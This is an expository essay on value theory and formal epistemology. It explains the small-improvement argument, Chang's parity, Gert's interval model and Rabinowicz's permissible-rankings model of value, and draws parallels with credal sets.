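# Degrees of Comparability: Formal Accounts of Graded Value Relations and Their Parallel with Imprecise Credences

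## Comparing options and beliefs without a complete ranking

Value theory, the philosophical study of what is good and what is better, has traditionally recognised three ways for two options to compare: the first is better than the second, worse, or equally good. Decision theory makes a matching assumption about preference. Standard probability theory likewise assumes that, of any two propositions, the first is more probable than the second, less probable, or equally probable. Some philosophers deny that every pair fits one of these three relations. A few go further and argue that failures of comparison come in degrees, so that two options can be close to comparable or far from it. Work on value and work on belief have developed in parallel, sometimes deliberately. For example, Wlodek Rabinowicz (2015), in *From Values to Probabilities*, applied his earlier model of values to probabilities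 with little change.

Every comparison of value is made in some respect. One rod can be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but not simply greater. In the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that "better" works the same way, and calls the respect the covering value. It may be as narrow as preventing scurvy, for which oranges are better than apples, or as broad as how good a holiday would be for the traveller, all things considered.

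On the traditional view, one of the three relations must hold once a covering value is fixed. This is plainly true for length, weight and age, as Andersson and Herlitz observe in *Value Incommensurability* (2022). Any two people, for example, are the same age or one of them is older. The dispute is over whether it is also true for goodness.

### The small-improvement argument

The case against the traditional view rests mainly on one short argument. Rabinowicz's favourite illustration is a choice between a holiday in Australia and one in South America. The trips are good in different ways, and a traveller who has studied both itineraries may still be unwilling to call either better. The travel agent then takes $100 off the Australian trip.

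1. The Australian trip is neither better nor worse than the South American trip.
2. The Australian trip with the discount is better than the Australian trip at full price.
3. The discounted Australian trip is not better than the South American trip.
4. If the two full-price trips were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, and so the discounted Australian trip would be better than the South American trip.
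5. By step 3 it is not. So the full-price trips are not equally good, and given step 1, none of the three relations holds between them.

Step 4 is hard to dispute. If two bags weigh exactly the same, adding a coin to one makes it heavier than the other. Some readers object to step 2 because they think a discount makes a trip cheaper but not better. For them, Rabinowicz replaces the $100 with an extra bush-walk. An opponent does better to dispute the judgements in steps 1 and 3.

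Chang named the argument, but others had used it earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at the pattern for preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In 1986, Joseph Raz applied it to a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and he called the possibility of such a one-sided improvement "the mark of incommensurability". From here on, two items are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

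Ignorance could produce the same judgements. Suppose the South American trip is better by about the value of a $400 discount, but the traveller cannot tell. The traveller will decline to call either trip better, and will also decline, correctly, to call the discounted Australian trip better than the South American one. These are the judgements the argument relies on, yet step 1 is false. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that the problem is lack of knowledge, since neither further study nor expert advice settles whether music is a higher art than sculpture. This counts against a hidden difference that more research would uncover, but less strongly against one that is unknowable. Vagueness is another possible explanation. Perhaps one of the three relations does hold but there is no fact about which, as John Broome has argued. Rabinowicz is inclined to believe that there are real cases of incommensurability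 but admits to not knowing how to prove it.

One objection to incomplete rankings of value comes from language. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl hold that every comparative in natural language is complete, so that of any two things to which an adjective applies, one has the quality to at least the same degree as the other. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) answered an early draft of Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's paper by imagining a society in which people stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Two cousins are then neither above, below nor level with each other. This comparative is intelligible and not vague. So even if actual languages have only complete comparatives, which Hájek and Rabinowicz are willing to grant for the sake of argument, an incomplete one is possible,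 and a theory of value could adopt it.

### Rankings with gaps

Reasoning about such cases requires a ranking that can leave some pairs of items unranked. The relation "at least as good as" is a quasi-order if it is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). One item is better than another when it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. Two items are equally good when each is at least as good as the other. Authors often call a quasi-order a "partial order", though strictly a partial order has no ties between distinct items.

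Completeness further requires that, of every two items, at least one is at least as good as the other. A complete quasi-order arranges all items in a single column, with ties at the same level. Without completeness, there can be several separate columns. For example, a ranking of four trips might place discounted Australia above full-price Australia, and discounted South America above full-price South America, without ranking either Australian trip against either South American one. This ranking orders only two of the six pairs.

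Assigning each trip a single number cannot represent these comparisons. If neither full-price trip has the higher number, their numbers are equal, so any increase to one makes it higher than the other.

A missing line is also different from a tie. Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), distinguishes being indifferent, which involves having determined that two things are equally preferable, from being undecided, which involves no such determination. Small improvements tell the two states apart, although a behaviourist may object that they look alike from outside because the traveller has to book something either way. An indifferent traveller will take whichever trip gets the $100 discount, while an undecided one may remain undecided.

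### Parity, and what one ought to prefer

Even if none of the three relations holds between the trips, they may still be comparable. Ruling this out requires what Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis, the claim that better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations of value. In Chang's intuitive gloss, a relation is positive if asserting it tells us something affirmative about how two things stand, as "kinder than" does but "not kinder than" does not.

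In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) rejects the thesis and proposes a fourth positive relation, being on a par. Two items are on a par when they are comparable, neither is better, and their differences rule out their being equally good. Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Parity is symmetric, like equality, but it is not transitive. If the trips are an example of parity, discounted Australia is on a par with South America, and South America with full-price Australia, but discounted Australia is better than full-price Australia.

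Chang argues that such items are comparable using the Chaining Argument, which involves a series of ever worse sculptors but adapts easily to the trips. Suppose the price of the Australian trip rises in steps of $100 until it is so expensive that the trip is plainly worse than the South American one, and so certainly comparable with it. Chang's principle is that between two very different items, a small difference in one dimension cannot turn comparability into incomparability. Each $100 reduction in price therefore leaves the two trips comparable, so the Australian trip at its original price must also be comparable with the South American trip.

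The principle looks like the weak point. A parallel principle, that a $100 step cannot turn "worse" into "not worse", would lead by the same chain to the false result that the original Australian trip is worse than the South American one. Some step, or some blurred stretch of steps, does turn "worse" into "not worse", so a defender of Chang has to explain why the same could not happen to comparability. Luke Elson asked in 2014 whether the Chaining Argument is a sorites, the kind of argument in which a heap supposedly remains a heap however many grains are removed, because removing one grain never makes the difference.

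We can also explain parity through the meaning of "better". On the fitting-attitude analysis, which Rabinowicz traces to Franz Brentano in 1889, facts about value are facts about which attitudes we ought to have. One item is better than another if and only if we ought to prefer it, and two items are equally good if and only if we ought to be indifferent between them. This "ought" concerns what is fitting and need not be moral. A traveller who would rather pay $100 more for the same Australian trip is making a mistake, but two travellers can have opposite preferences between South America and the discounted Australian trip without either being mistaken. The analysis therefore allows pairs of items for which no particular attitude is required.

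Opposite preferences can be equally fitting only if preferring something is different from judging it better. Otherwise, a traveller who preferred Australia while granting that his companion's opposite preference was just as fitting would contradict himself. Rabinowicz holds that preference is an attitude akin to desire, not a judgement. Even if the preferred trip always looks better to the person who prefers it, that person can recognise that this is only an appearance, as we do when a straight stick looks bent in water.

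Philosophers define "incommensurable" and "incomparable" differently. Chang calls items incommensurable when no common scale of units can measure them precisely. This usage comes from the Pythagoreans, who discovered lengths whose ratio can't be expressed in whole numbers, and it allows one option to be better than another even if the two are incommensurable. Chang calls items incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. Raz treats the two words as synonyms. This report uses Rabinowicz's definitions, in which "incommensurable" is the broad term and "incomparable" is much narrower. Two items are incomparable in this sense when it is impermissible to prefer either one and also impermissible to be indifferent between them. The trips are not incomparable in this sense, because preferring Australia is permissible.

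### Credences and credal sets

Similar questions arise for belief. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* gives the example of a cook who is 0.7 confident that a stew will turn out splendidly. On the standard view, a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability. One such rule is that the credences in two incompatible propositions add up to the credence that one or the other is true, so a rational person with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow has credence 0.4 in no rain. Since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, a person with a precise credence in every proposition has a complete ranking of propositions by confidence.

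Real opinions are often less complete. Konek reports having no view on whether copper is more likely to exceed £2 a pound by a given year than nickel is to exceed £3. Such gaps may mean that people fall short of an ideal. Alternatively, thin or unspecific evidence may call for an equally incomplete opinion, which Konek lists among the motives for allowing gaps. The usual formal device is a credal set, a set of probability functions that together represent one person's state of mind. The person is more confident in one proposition than another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher probability, and equally confident only if every function gives the two the same probability.

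Suppose the committee members' credences in rain tomorrow run from 0.3 to 0.7. Their credences in no rain also run from 0.3 to 0.7. A member with credence 0.3 in rain thinks rain is less likely than no rain, and a member with credence 0.7 thinks it is more likely. The person they represent is therefore neither more confident in rain than in no rain, nor less confident, nor equally confident in both.

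Rabinowicz adds the equivalent of the $100 by joining "rain" with "or" to an unrelated and improbable proposition, such as that a certain lottery ticket will win, to which every member assigns a credence of 0.01. A member whose credence in rain is p then has a credence of p + 0.01(1 − p) in "rain or a winning ticket", which ranges from 0.307 to 0.703 across the members. Every member assigns a higher credence to this sweetened proposition than to rain, so the person is more confident in it than in rain. But the member that assigns it 0.307 assigns 0.7 to no rain, so the person is still not more confident in the sweetened proposition than in no rain. The case has the same structure as the trips, with rain corresponding to Australia and no rain to South America.

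The example also shows why recording only the range of credences for each proposition is not enough. The ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.307 to 0.703 overlap almost entirely, so we cannot tell from them that every member gives the sweetened proposition a higher credence. To see that, we have to compare the two credences within each member.

Miriam Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, finds the same pattern in an ordinary case that involves no committee. A detective knows that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 name Smith, and the gun was Smith's, but the footprints belong to Jones and a lie detector that is right 71% of the time points to Jones. The detective has no idea who did it, and then learns that 69 witnesses, not 68, named Smith. This is some further evidence against Smith, but it does not seem enough to make Smith the more likely culprit.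 By contrast, someone who thinks a coin is fair should become more confident in heads than in tails on the slightest evidence of a bias towards heads. A precise credence cannot represent the detective's attitude, though it can represent the attitude to the coin.

As with the trips, a sceptic can appeal to ignorance and say that perhaps the detective has an exact credence but cannot introspect it. Isaac Levi rejected this explanation for at least some cases, writing that declining to settle on a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary on the evidence (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Schoenfield takes a middle position. She argues that the evidence always supports some precise credence, but that what we ought to believe depends partly on our cognitive capacities, and that creatures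 like us need not match the evidence exactly. So even people who accept the pattern disagree about whether the gap lies in the evidence or in the believer. John Maynard Keynes had already argued in 1921 that some probabilities cannot be ranked.

The parallel needs care because a credal set describes one person's state of mind, whereas the claim about the trips was about their value. "Better" corresponds to "more probable", and preference corresponds to confidence.

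The definitions so far ignore that two unranked propositions can be more or less close to being ranked. Sweetening the rain proposition more generously shows this. With a lottery ticket that has a 0.01 chance of winning, "rain or a winning ticket" is more likely than no rain for every member whose credence in rain is above about 0.497. The threshold falls to about 0.444 with a ticket at 0.2, and to a third with a ticket at 0.5. Once the ticket's chance passes about 0.57, the whole committee agrees. Until then the two propositions are unranked, but they get closer to being ranked as the chance rises. Larger discounts on the Australian trip would seem to have the same effect.

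Philosophers usually treat incommensurability as all-or-nothing. Hájek and Rabinowicz argue that it comes in degrees, and they compare the change they want in value theory to the move from plain belief to degrees of belief. If they are right, we still need to know what the degrees measure. Their answer is the extent to which permissible preferences agree. Other candidates are the proportion of ways of making "better" precise that make a comparison true, how firm one person's preference is, and how much of a ranking is missing.

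## The force of reasons as a range: Gert's model of parity

If two well-informed travellers can prefer opposite trips without either making a mistake, their reasons must permit both preferences. The philosopher Joshua Gert explains how they can by arguing, in *Requiring and justifying* (2003), that a reason for action has two separable strengths. Many accounts give each reason only one, so that a rational person acts on the stronger side unless the two sides are exactly tied. On Gert's account, a reason's justifying strength is its capacity to make an otherwise irrational act rationally permissible. Its requiring strength is its capacity to make an act rationally required that one could otherwise rationally omit, a definition from his 2004 book *Brute Rationality* quoted in Metapsychology's review. The book's central claim, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that no amount of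 justification for an act is enough by itself to require anyone to perform it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* illustrates the idea with a passer-by who can save a child from a burning building only by suffering severe burns. Both going in and staying outside seem permissible. Suppose the reason to avoid the burns has a justifying strength of 500 and a requiring strength of 5, while the reason to save the child has 100 of each. An act is permissible when the requiring strength behind each alternative does not outweigh the justifying strength behind the act. Staying outside is permissible because its justifying strength of 500 exceeds the requiring strength of 100 behind going in. Going in is also permissible, because its justifying strength of 100 exceeds the requiring strength of 5 behind staying outside. The numbers are invented, and the example concerns moral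 permissibility while Gert's subject is rationality, but the structure is the same.

These permissions survive small changes in the reasons. If the child is holding a small dog, the reason to go in gets stronger, perhaps rising from 100 to 110, but staying outside is still permissible. If each reason had a single strength, both acts would be permissible only in an exact tie, and a tie at 5 would break as soon as one side reached 5.001. The $100 discount on the Australian trip illustrates the same point about value. In *Fitting the view into the contemporary debate*, Gert (2009) concludes that a rational person need not always act on the stronger of two opposed reasons, whether we measure justifying or requiring strength. For example, the passer-by who saves the child acts against the reason with more justifying strength, and the one who stays outside acts against the reason with more requiring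 strength. *Perform a Justified Option* (Gert 2014) uses this distinction to help explain why people usually have so many rational options.

Selim Berker rejects the distinction in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*. Berker argues that a reason's weight cannot be defined by the conditions under which an act ends up required or permitted overall, and that the proposed rules for combining the two weights have wildly implausible results. Even if Berker is right, Gert's model of value could still hold, because it depends only on the latitude, not on this explanation of it.

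### Options as intervals

Gert presented the model in a 2004 article, "Value and Parity". It represents each option by an interval that runs from the weakest to the strongest preference for it that is rationally permissible. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, writes the interval for an option x as [x<sub>min</sub>, x<sub>max</sub>]. Gert's Range Rule then defines "better":

x is better than y if and only if x<sub>min</sub> > y<sub>max</sub>.

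So x counts as better than y only if the weakest permissible desire for x is stronger than the strongest permissible desire for y. This rule has the same form as the test for the passer-by. If we read the bottom of an interval as the requiring strength of the reasons for an option, and the top as their justifying strength, then x is better than y exactly when choosing y over x would fail that test.

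Suppose the permissible strengths for the Australian trip are [10, 20] and those for the South American trip are [15, 35]. One traveller wants Australia with strength 18 and South America with strength 16, and so prefers Australia. Another wants Australia with strength 12 and South America with strength 30, and so prefers South America. A third wants both with strength 17 and is indifferent. Gert assumes that any combination of permissible strengths is itself permissible, so none of the three is mistaken. The trips are therefore on a par, in the sense that it is permissible to prefer either one.

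If the discounted Australian trip has the interval [21, 31], its minimum exceeds 20, so it is better than the full-price trip. But its interval still overlaps South America's, so those two trips remain on a par. The model thus yields every judgement in the small-improvement argument. In Gert's own example, which uses pains instead of trips, a day of itching from poison ivy is better than a week of it, but neither is better or worse than having a tooth filled.

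Gert himself used "parity" more narrowly, for pairs of items that call for the same attitudes in comparison with every third item. Rabinowicz objects that this would make parity transitive. Gert's definition would also mean that anything better than Australia had to be better than South America, which the discount example is supposed to disprove.

Gert's article set out to defend the traditional trichotomy of better, worse and equally good by explaining parity in terms of mistakes in choice. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, replies that Gert explains the three traditional relations in the same way, so the explanation does not give parity a lower standing than the other three.

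Chang also objects to defining "better" as "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake", because this rules out satisficing by definition. Satisficing is the view that it can be rational to pass over the best option for one that is good enough. Rabinowicz thinks the usual examples confuse two covering values. A hotel manager who gives an impoverished family an ordinary room instead of the presidential suite can agree that the suite is better as accommodation while holding that the room is no worse as shelter. This answers the hotel example, but a convinced satisficer will say that one may settle for less even when the covering value is held fixed.

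### A discount on each trip

The model fails when the travel agent takes $100 off the South American trip as well. The discounted South American trip is better than the same trip at full price. But if taking $100 off the Australian trip does not make it better than the South American one, taking $100 off the South American trip should not make it better than the Australian one either.

The Range Rule cannot accommodate all of this. The discounted South American trip is better than the full-price one, at [15, 35], only if its minimum is above 35. If its interval is [36, 56], it is also better than the Australian trip at [10, 20], and even than the discounted Australian trip at [21, 31]. Rabinowicz proves that no other numbers would help. Let x and y be the full-price trips, and x+ and y+ the discounted ones.

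1. Each discounted trip is better than its full-price version, so the Range Rule gives x+<sub>min</sub> > x<sub>max</sub> and y+<sub>min</sub> > y<sub>max</sub>.
2. Either x<sub>max</sub> is at least as high as y<sub>max</sub>, or y<sub>max</sub> is at least as high as x<sub>max</sub>.
3. If x<sub>max</sub> ≥ y<sub>max</sub>, then x+<sub>min</sub> > y<sub>max</sub>, so x+ is better than y.
4. If y<sub>max</sub> ≥ x<sub>max</sub>, then y+<sub>min</sub> > x<sub>max</sub>, so y+ is better than x.

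So whenever x+ is better than x and y+ is better than y, either x+ is better than y or y+ is better than x. A transitive relation that meets this condition and never holds in both directions is called an interval order. By a standard result that Rabinowicz cites from Peter Fishburn, the Range Rule can represent only interval orders, at least when the options can be listed one by one. The four trips do not form an interval order. Rabinowicz learned this point in the 1970s from Sven Danielsson, who published it in 1983 in a Swedish paper whose title means "How one cannot measure well-being".

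Chang has a shorter version of the argument. Under the Range Rule, an improved option's whole interval must lie above the original's maximum. So if two options' intervals overlap, any improvement to the one with the higher maximum, however small, makes it better than the other. With the intervals above, taking a single cent off the price of the South American trip would make it better than the Australian trip, provided that the cent improves it at all.

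### Why separate intervals fail

The problem starts with the claim that the weakest permissible preference for the discounted trip to Australia must be stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the full-price trip. Travellers can reasonably differ a great deal over how much they want to see Australia, and $100 matters little by comparison. Rabinowicz suggests that if the full-price trip has the interval [10, 30], the discounted trip should have something like [11, 31].

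But the model allows every combination of strengths. With these intervals, a traveller could permissibly want the full-price trip with strength 30 and the discounted one with strength 11, and so prefer to pay $100 more for the same holiday. We want to require that each person prefer the discounted trip more strongly than the full-price one. This requirement links two strengths within one person's preferences, and an interval for each option cannot express it. The Range Rule can prevent the absurd combination only if the two intervals do not overlap at all, which causes the trouble with South America. The committee members' credences about rain also had overlapping ranges, although every member ranked the sweetened proposition higher. Rabinowicz shows that an interval model fails for probabilities too, and his own model of value replaces the separate intervals with permissible rankings of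 all the options.

Two identical packages for the Australian trip show the same defect. They are surely equally good, but if each has the interval [10, 20], a traveller may want one with strength 20 and the other with strength 10, so the model puts them on a par. Distinct options can be equally good only if both intervals are the same single point. Chang first raised this objection about an item compared with itself, and Rabinowicz replied that a person can have only one strength of preference for an item at a time. This reply does not cover the two packages, which are distinct items. The model also has no sensible place for incomparability. Any two non-empty intervals make some preference or indifference permissible, so an incomparable item would need an empty interval, and it would then be incomparable with everything else.

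Unrestricted combinations also cause trouble over a series of choices. A traveller with a discounted ticket to Australia could swap it for one to South America, and then swap that for a full-price ticket to Australia. Each swap is permissible on its own, but together they leave the traveller $100 worse off. Gert adds a consistency requirement, under which a person's choices must not depend on assigning conflicting strengths to the same options. Chang calls this constraint "free-floating" because the intervals do not generate it. On Chang's view, sensitivity to earlier choices is part of what distinguishes parity from equality. Cycling through equally good options never leaves anyone worse off, whereas for someone who gave up the discounted Australia ticket for South America, it is no longer permissible to swap to the full-price one.

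### A weaker rule

Changing the rule might save the intervals. Rabinowicz considers counting x as better than y whenever x has both the higher minimum and the higher maximum, even if the intervals overlap. This works for the four trips if full-price Australia is [10, 30], discounted Australia is [11, 31], full-price South America is [5, 40], and discounted South America is [6, 41]. Each discount makes its trip better, but no Australian trip is better or worse than a South American one, because the Australian trips have higher minimums and the South American trips have higher maximums.

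The weaker rule breaks the link between "better" and required preference, since the traveller may still assign 30 to full-price Australia and 11 to the discounted trip. It also cannot represent every plausible pattern of value. In effect, it ranks the options once by their minimums and once by their maximums, and calls one option better when the two rankings agree, but some patterns need a third ranking. Rabinowicz constructs such a pattern from six items that vary in three good-making attributes, where small gains in one attribute do not clearly make up for small losses in another.

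Chang reaches the same conclusion using an example about fruit juice. She first proves that, on some modest assumptions, only one interval rule allows for parity. It resembles the weaker rule, except that the items may tie on one of the two bounds. Under this rule, two items are on a par only when one interval lies strictly inside the other, so if three items are all on a par, their intervals must be nested. Suppose that apple juice is [1, 9], orange juice [2, 8] and pineapple juice [3, 7]. A cocktail of apple and pineapple that is tastier than either juice alone must have a minimum of at least 3 and a maximum of at least 9, which also makes it tastier than orange juice. But the cocktail could surely improve on both of its ingredients without being tastier than a third juice with a quite different taste. If so, intervals are unsuitable for modelling parity under any rule.

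Gert later conceded that Chang and Rabinowicz had found serious formal problems in his model. His 2015 reply, *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement*, offers an improved interval model but mainly aims to derive it from an account of practical rationality. He now regards his view, Chang's and Rabinowicz's as supporting one another.

### Chang's differences without direction

Chang does not accept that facts about value reduce to facts about permissible preference. Her own account starts from the difference in value between two items, which can favour one item or neither and can have some size or none. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, she uses "incomparable" in her own sense, to mean that no positive relation holds, and sorts the relations of value as follows.

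| Relation | Does the difference favour one item? | Size of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better or worse | Yes | Above zero |
| Equally good | No | Zero |
| On a par | No | Above zero |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | None, not even zero |

Like equality, parity thus favours neither item, but like betterness, it involves a difference that has a size. In 1997, Chang compared this difference to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 air miles in no particular direction.

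Erik Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds the idea of a difference in value without a direction obscure. He grants that a difference can be stated without its direction. If one item has 5 units of value and another has 3, they differ by 2 units whichever we mention first. But the item with 5 units is still better, and the comparison with distance does not explain how there could be a difference in value with no underlying direction. Goodness, length and price are things that one item can have more of than another, but no city has more distance than another. We could compare the cities by how far north they are, but that comparison has a direction.

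Chang might say instead that items on a par differ in the quality of their value rather than its quantity. Carlson replies that "better" and "equally good" would then apply only between items of the same quality. Comparability would seem to stop at the boundaries between qualities, so parity would be hard to distinguish from incomparability.

In her later article, Chang considers how a difference can have size but no direction. Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in very different ways, so the difference in their creativity has size, but it favours neither because both were creative geniuses. She suggests that we find this puzzling because we think of value as being like weight, where any nonzero difference makes one thing heavier than the other. Differences can also have size without units, since we can rank them against one another. For example, the difference in creativity between Mozart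 and Michelangelo may be smaller than that between Mozart and Talentlessi, an imaginary artist with no talent.

This reply gives the word "size" a use, but it moves closer to the reading on which parity concerns quality. Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable because they are, in Chang's phrase, "in the same neighbourhood" of creativity. Chang accepts that some items in the same neighbourhood are equally good, so being in the same neighbourhood cannot define parity. She offers no definition because she takes parity to be as basic as "better" and thinks the case for it has to be made piecemeal.

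Carlson's remedy is to define parity using only "better". His definition counts the two trips as on a par if neither is better than the other and the Australian trip can be improved to a point where it is still not better than the South American trip, but any further improvement, of whatever kind, would make it better. The definition also allows for three corresponding tests, which improve the South American trip or make one of the trips worse. Rabinowicz objects that the verdict depends on which items exist. If only x, y and z existed, and the only betterness relation among them were that z is better than x, the definition would put x and y on a par even if no attitude to the pair were permissible. Carlson intends the definition to cover all possible bearers of value, which excludes such cases. But to show that the pairs it picks out are comparable, he relies on Chang's Chaining Argument,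 so anyone who regards that argument as a sorites will not be convinced.

### Parity and imprecision

Derek Parfit had a related idea, which he first called rough comparability and later imprecise comparability. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he denied that either Proust or Keats must have been the greater writer if they were not exactly equally great, because he thought no such precision was possible even in principle.

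Chang agrees that differences in value can be imprecise, meaning that they have a size but no unit measures it. Achieving a lifetime's goal does much more for a life than a gourmet meal, but not by an exact multiple such as 6.4. The goal is still better than the meal, so being imprecisely better is one way of being better. But Chang argues that being imprecisely equally good is not a way of being equally good, because two trips can remain imprecisely equal after one is discounted by $100, even though the discount would make equally good trips unequal. Chang therefore treats imprecise equality as a fourth relation and proposes calling it parity.

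Parfit also held that two very different things cannot be precisely equally good. Chang replies that they can be equally good in the ordinary sense. Coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate may be equally enjoyable if enjoyment is so coarse that any noticeable improvement to one would make it more enjoyable than the other. Yet both drinks might be only imprecisely equal to coffee with an extra shot of espresso. Very different things could then stand in any of four relations rather than three.

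The disagreement depends partly on how we read Parfit. Chang infers from his published remarks and from conversation that he meant to keep the traditional three relations, each in a precise and an imprecise version, but she admits she may have misread him. If he was willing to treat imprecise equality as a relation in its own right, little would separate it from parity.

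## Better as agreement among permissible rankings: Rabinowicz's model

The interval model failed because it fixed the permissible attitudes to each trip separately. Rabinowicz's 2008 model instead uses a person's ranking of all the trips together as its basic unit. The model consists of a domain, which is the set of items being compared, and a class K of all permissible rankings of that domain. A ranking is permissible if someone acquainted with the items could have it as their all-things-considered preference ordering without making a mistake.

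Each ranking in K is a quasi-order of weak preference (preference or indifference), so it may leave some pairs unranked and need not assign numbers to strength of preference. K must contain at least one ranking. If it were empty, any claim about "every ranking in K" would be trivially true, and each trip would count as better than the other. This requirement rules out situations in which every possible attitude to a pair is a mistake, and Rabinowicz acknowledges that philosophers who believe in such dilemmas may object.

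The relations of value then depend on how the rankings in K place the two items:

- x is **better** than y if and only if x ranks above y in every ranking in K.
- x and y are **equally good** if and only if they rank level in every ranking in K.
- x and y are **on a par** if and only if x ranks above y in some rankings in K and below y in others.
- x and y are **incomparable** if and only if every ranking in K leaves them unranked.

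The definition of "better" restates the fitting-attitude analysis, since a preference that occurs in every permissible ranking is one that we ought to have.

Rabinowicz's model can accommodate the four trips that were a counterexample to the interval model. Suppose that K contains these three rankings, with the most preferred trips at the top.

| Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
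| Discounted Australia | Discounted South America | Discounted Australia and discounted South America |
| Australia | South America | Australia and South America |
| Discounted South America | Discounted Australia | |
| South America | Australia | |

All three rankings put each discounted trip above the same trip at full price, so each discount makes its trip better. But ranking 1 puts even full-price Australia above discounted South America, and ranking 2 puts even full-price South America above discounted Australia, so each Australian trip is on a par with each South American one. Rankings 1 and 2 are enough for this result, and ranking 3 adds the permission to be indifferent.

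The model also counts the two identical packages for the Australian trip as equally good, because they tie in every permissible ranking, however much travellers disagree about Australia itself. It needs only three rankings to represent the pattern of six items that even the weaker interval rule could not represent.

### Where the rankings come from

Travellers usually compare trips in several respects, and the overall ranking depends on how much weight each respect gets. As Hájek and Rabinowicz put it, incommensurability typically arises where there are no fixed "exchange rates" between respects. A range of weightings is then admissible, and each generates a permissible ranking.

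Suppose that only wildlife and history matter, and that each trip has a score out of 10 for both. Australia gets 8 for wildlife and 4 for history, and South America gets 5 and 7. A $100 discount pays for small extras that add 0.2 to both of a trip's scores. If wildlife has weight w and history has weight 1 − w, the totals at full price are:

Australia: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

South America: 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

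Suppose every weight w from 0.3 to 0.7 is admissible. At 0.7, Australia scores 6.8 and South America scores 5.8 even with the discount, which gives ranking 1. At 0.3, South America scores 6.4 and discounted Australia scores 5.4, which gives ranking 2. At 0.5, both full-price trips score 6, which gives ranking 3. Weights close to 0.5 produce a few more rankings, in which a discount on one trip is enough to put it ahead, but these do not change how any two of the four trips are related.

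The example also shows how a traveller can prefer Australia without judging it better. The traveller gives wildlife a weight of 0.7 but recognises that 0.3 would have been just as reasonable. If only weights above 0.5 were admissible, Australia would be better. Whether it is better therefore depends on which weights are admissible, and the model has no test for this because Rabinowicz treats the notion of a requirement as primitive.

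Rabinowicz credits the idea of deriving a relation from the agreement of several rankings to the economist Amartya Sen, who was using it by 1973. In Sen's version, each ranking reflects a single aspect of the items or a single value commitment, and one item is definitely better than another when all of these rankings put it higher. Rabinowicz's K contains only overall rankings, which makes a difference when a large gain in one respect comes with a small loss in another. A third trip, for example, might score 9 for wildlife and 6.8 for history. South America scores 7 for history, so a ranking by history alone puts it higher, and the single-respect rankings do not agree that the third trip is better. But the third trip has the higher total at every admissible weight, so it is better in Rabinowicz's model.

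Isaac Levi's permissible rankings are closer to K because they compare options in all respects at once. But Levi treats them as valuations of the options, and Rabinowicz points out that Levi uses them to determine which choices are admissible, not to construct a further value relation.

Treating the rankings as valuations would cause a problem for a theory of parity. In her 2002 book *Making Comparisons Count*, Chang sketched a model in which each item has many legitimate assignments of value, and two items are on a par when the assignments disagree about which is better. Rabinowicz asks how an assignment that puts Mozart above Michelangelo could be legitimate if the two are on a par, since it would then be false that Mozart is better. Preferences avoid this problem, because two people can have opposite preferences without contradicting each other. Chang's model also has no unranked pairs,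 and neither do the rankings that Sen combines. The rankings in K must allow unranked pairs, because otherwise no two items could be incomparable.

### Fifteen relations

A person comparing x and y can prefer x, prefer y, be indifferent, or have no settled stance, which Rabinowicz calls a gap. Someone with a gap sees reasons on both sides but has not balanced them, and if forced to choose, will choose without resolving the conflict.

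For any pair, the permissible stances are those that occur in at least one ranking in K. Each of the four stances is either permissible or not, which makes 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible combinations. Since K contains at least one ranking, at least one stance must be permissible, which leaves 15.

| Type | Permissible stances | Relation of x to y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prefer x | Better |
| 2 | Prefer x, indifferent | At least as good, but neither better nor equally good |
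| 3 | Indifferent | Equally good |
| 4 | Prefer y, indifferent | At most as good, but neither worse nor equally good |
| 5 | Prefer y | Worse |
| 6 | Prefer x, prefer y | On a par |
| 7 | Prefer x, prefer y, indifferent | On a par |
| 8 | Prefer x, prefer y, gap | On a par |
| 9 | All four | On a par |
| 10 | Prefer x, gap | No standard name |
| 11 | Prefer x, indifferent, gap | No standard name |
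| 12 | Indifferent, gap | No standard name |
| 13 | Prefer y, indifferent, gap | No standard name |
| 14 | Prefer y, gap | No standard name |
| 15 | Gap | Incomparable |

Chang proposed parity as a single fourth relation, but on this analysis it is a family of four relations. Rabinowicz agrees with her that items on a par are comparable, because a gap between them is not required.

Larger discounts change which type in the table describes the two trips. At full price, the admissible weights allow a traveller to prefer either trip or to be indifferent, which is type 7. A $600 discount on the Australian trip adds 1.2 to both of its scores. Its total then equals South America's, at 6.4, when the weight is 0.3, and is higher at every other admissible weight. A traveller may now prefer Australia or be indifferent, but may not prefer South America, so the trips are type 2. Any larger discount makes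 Australia better.

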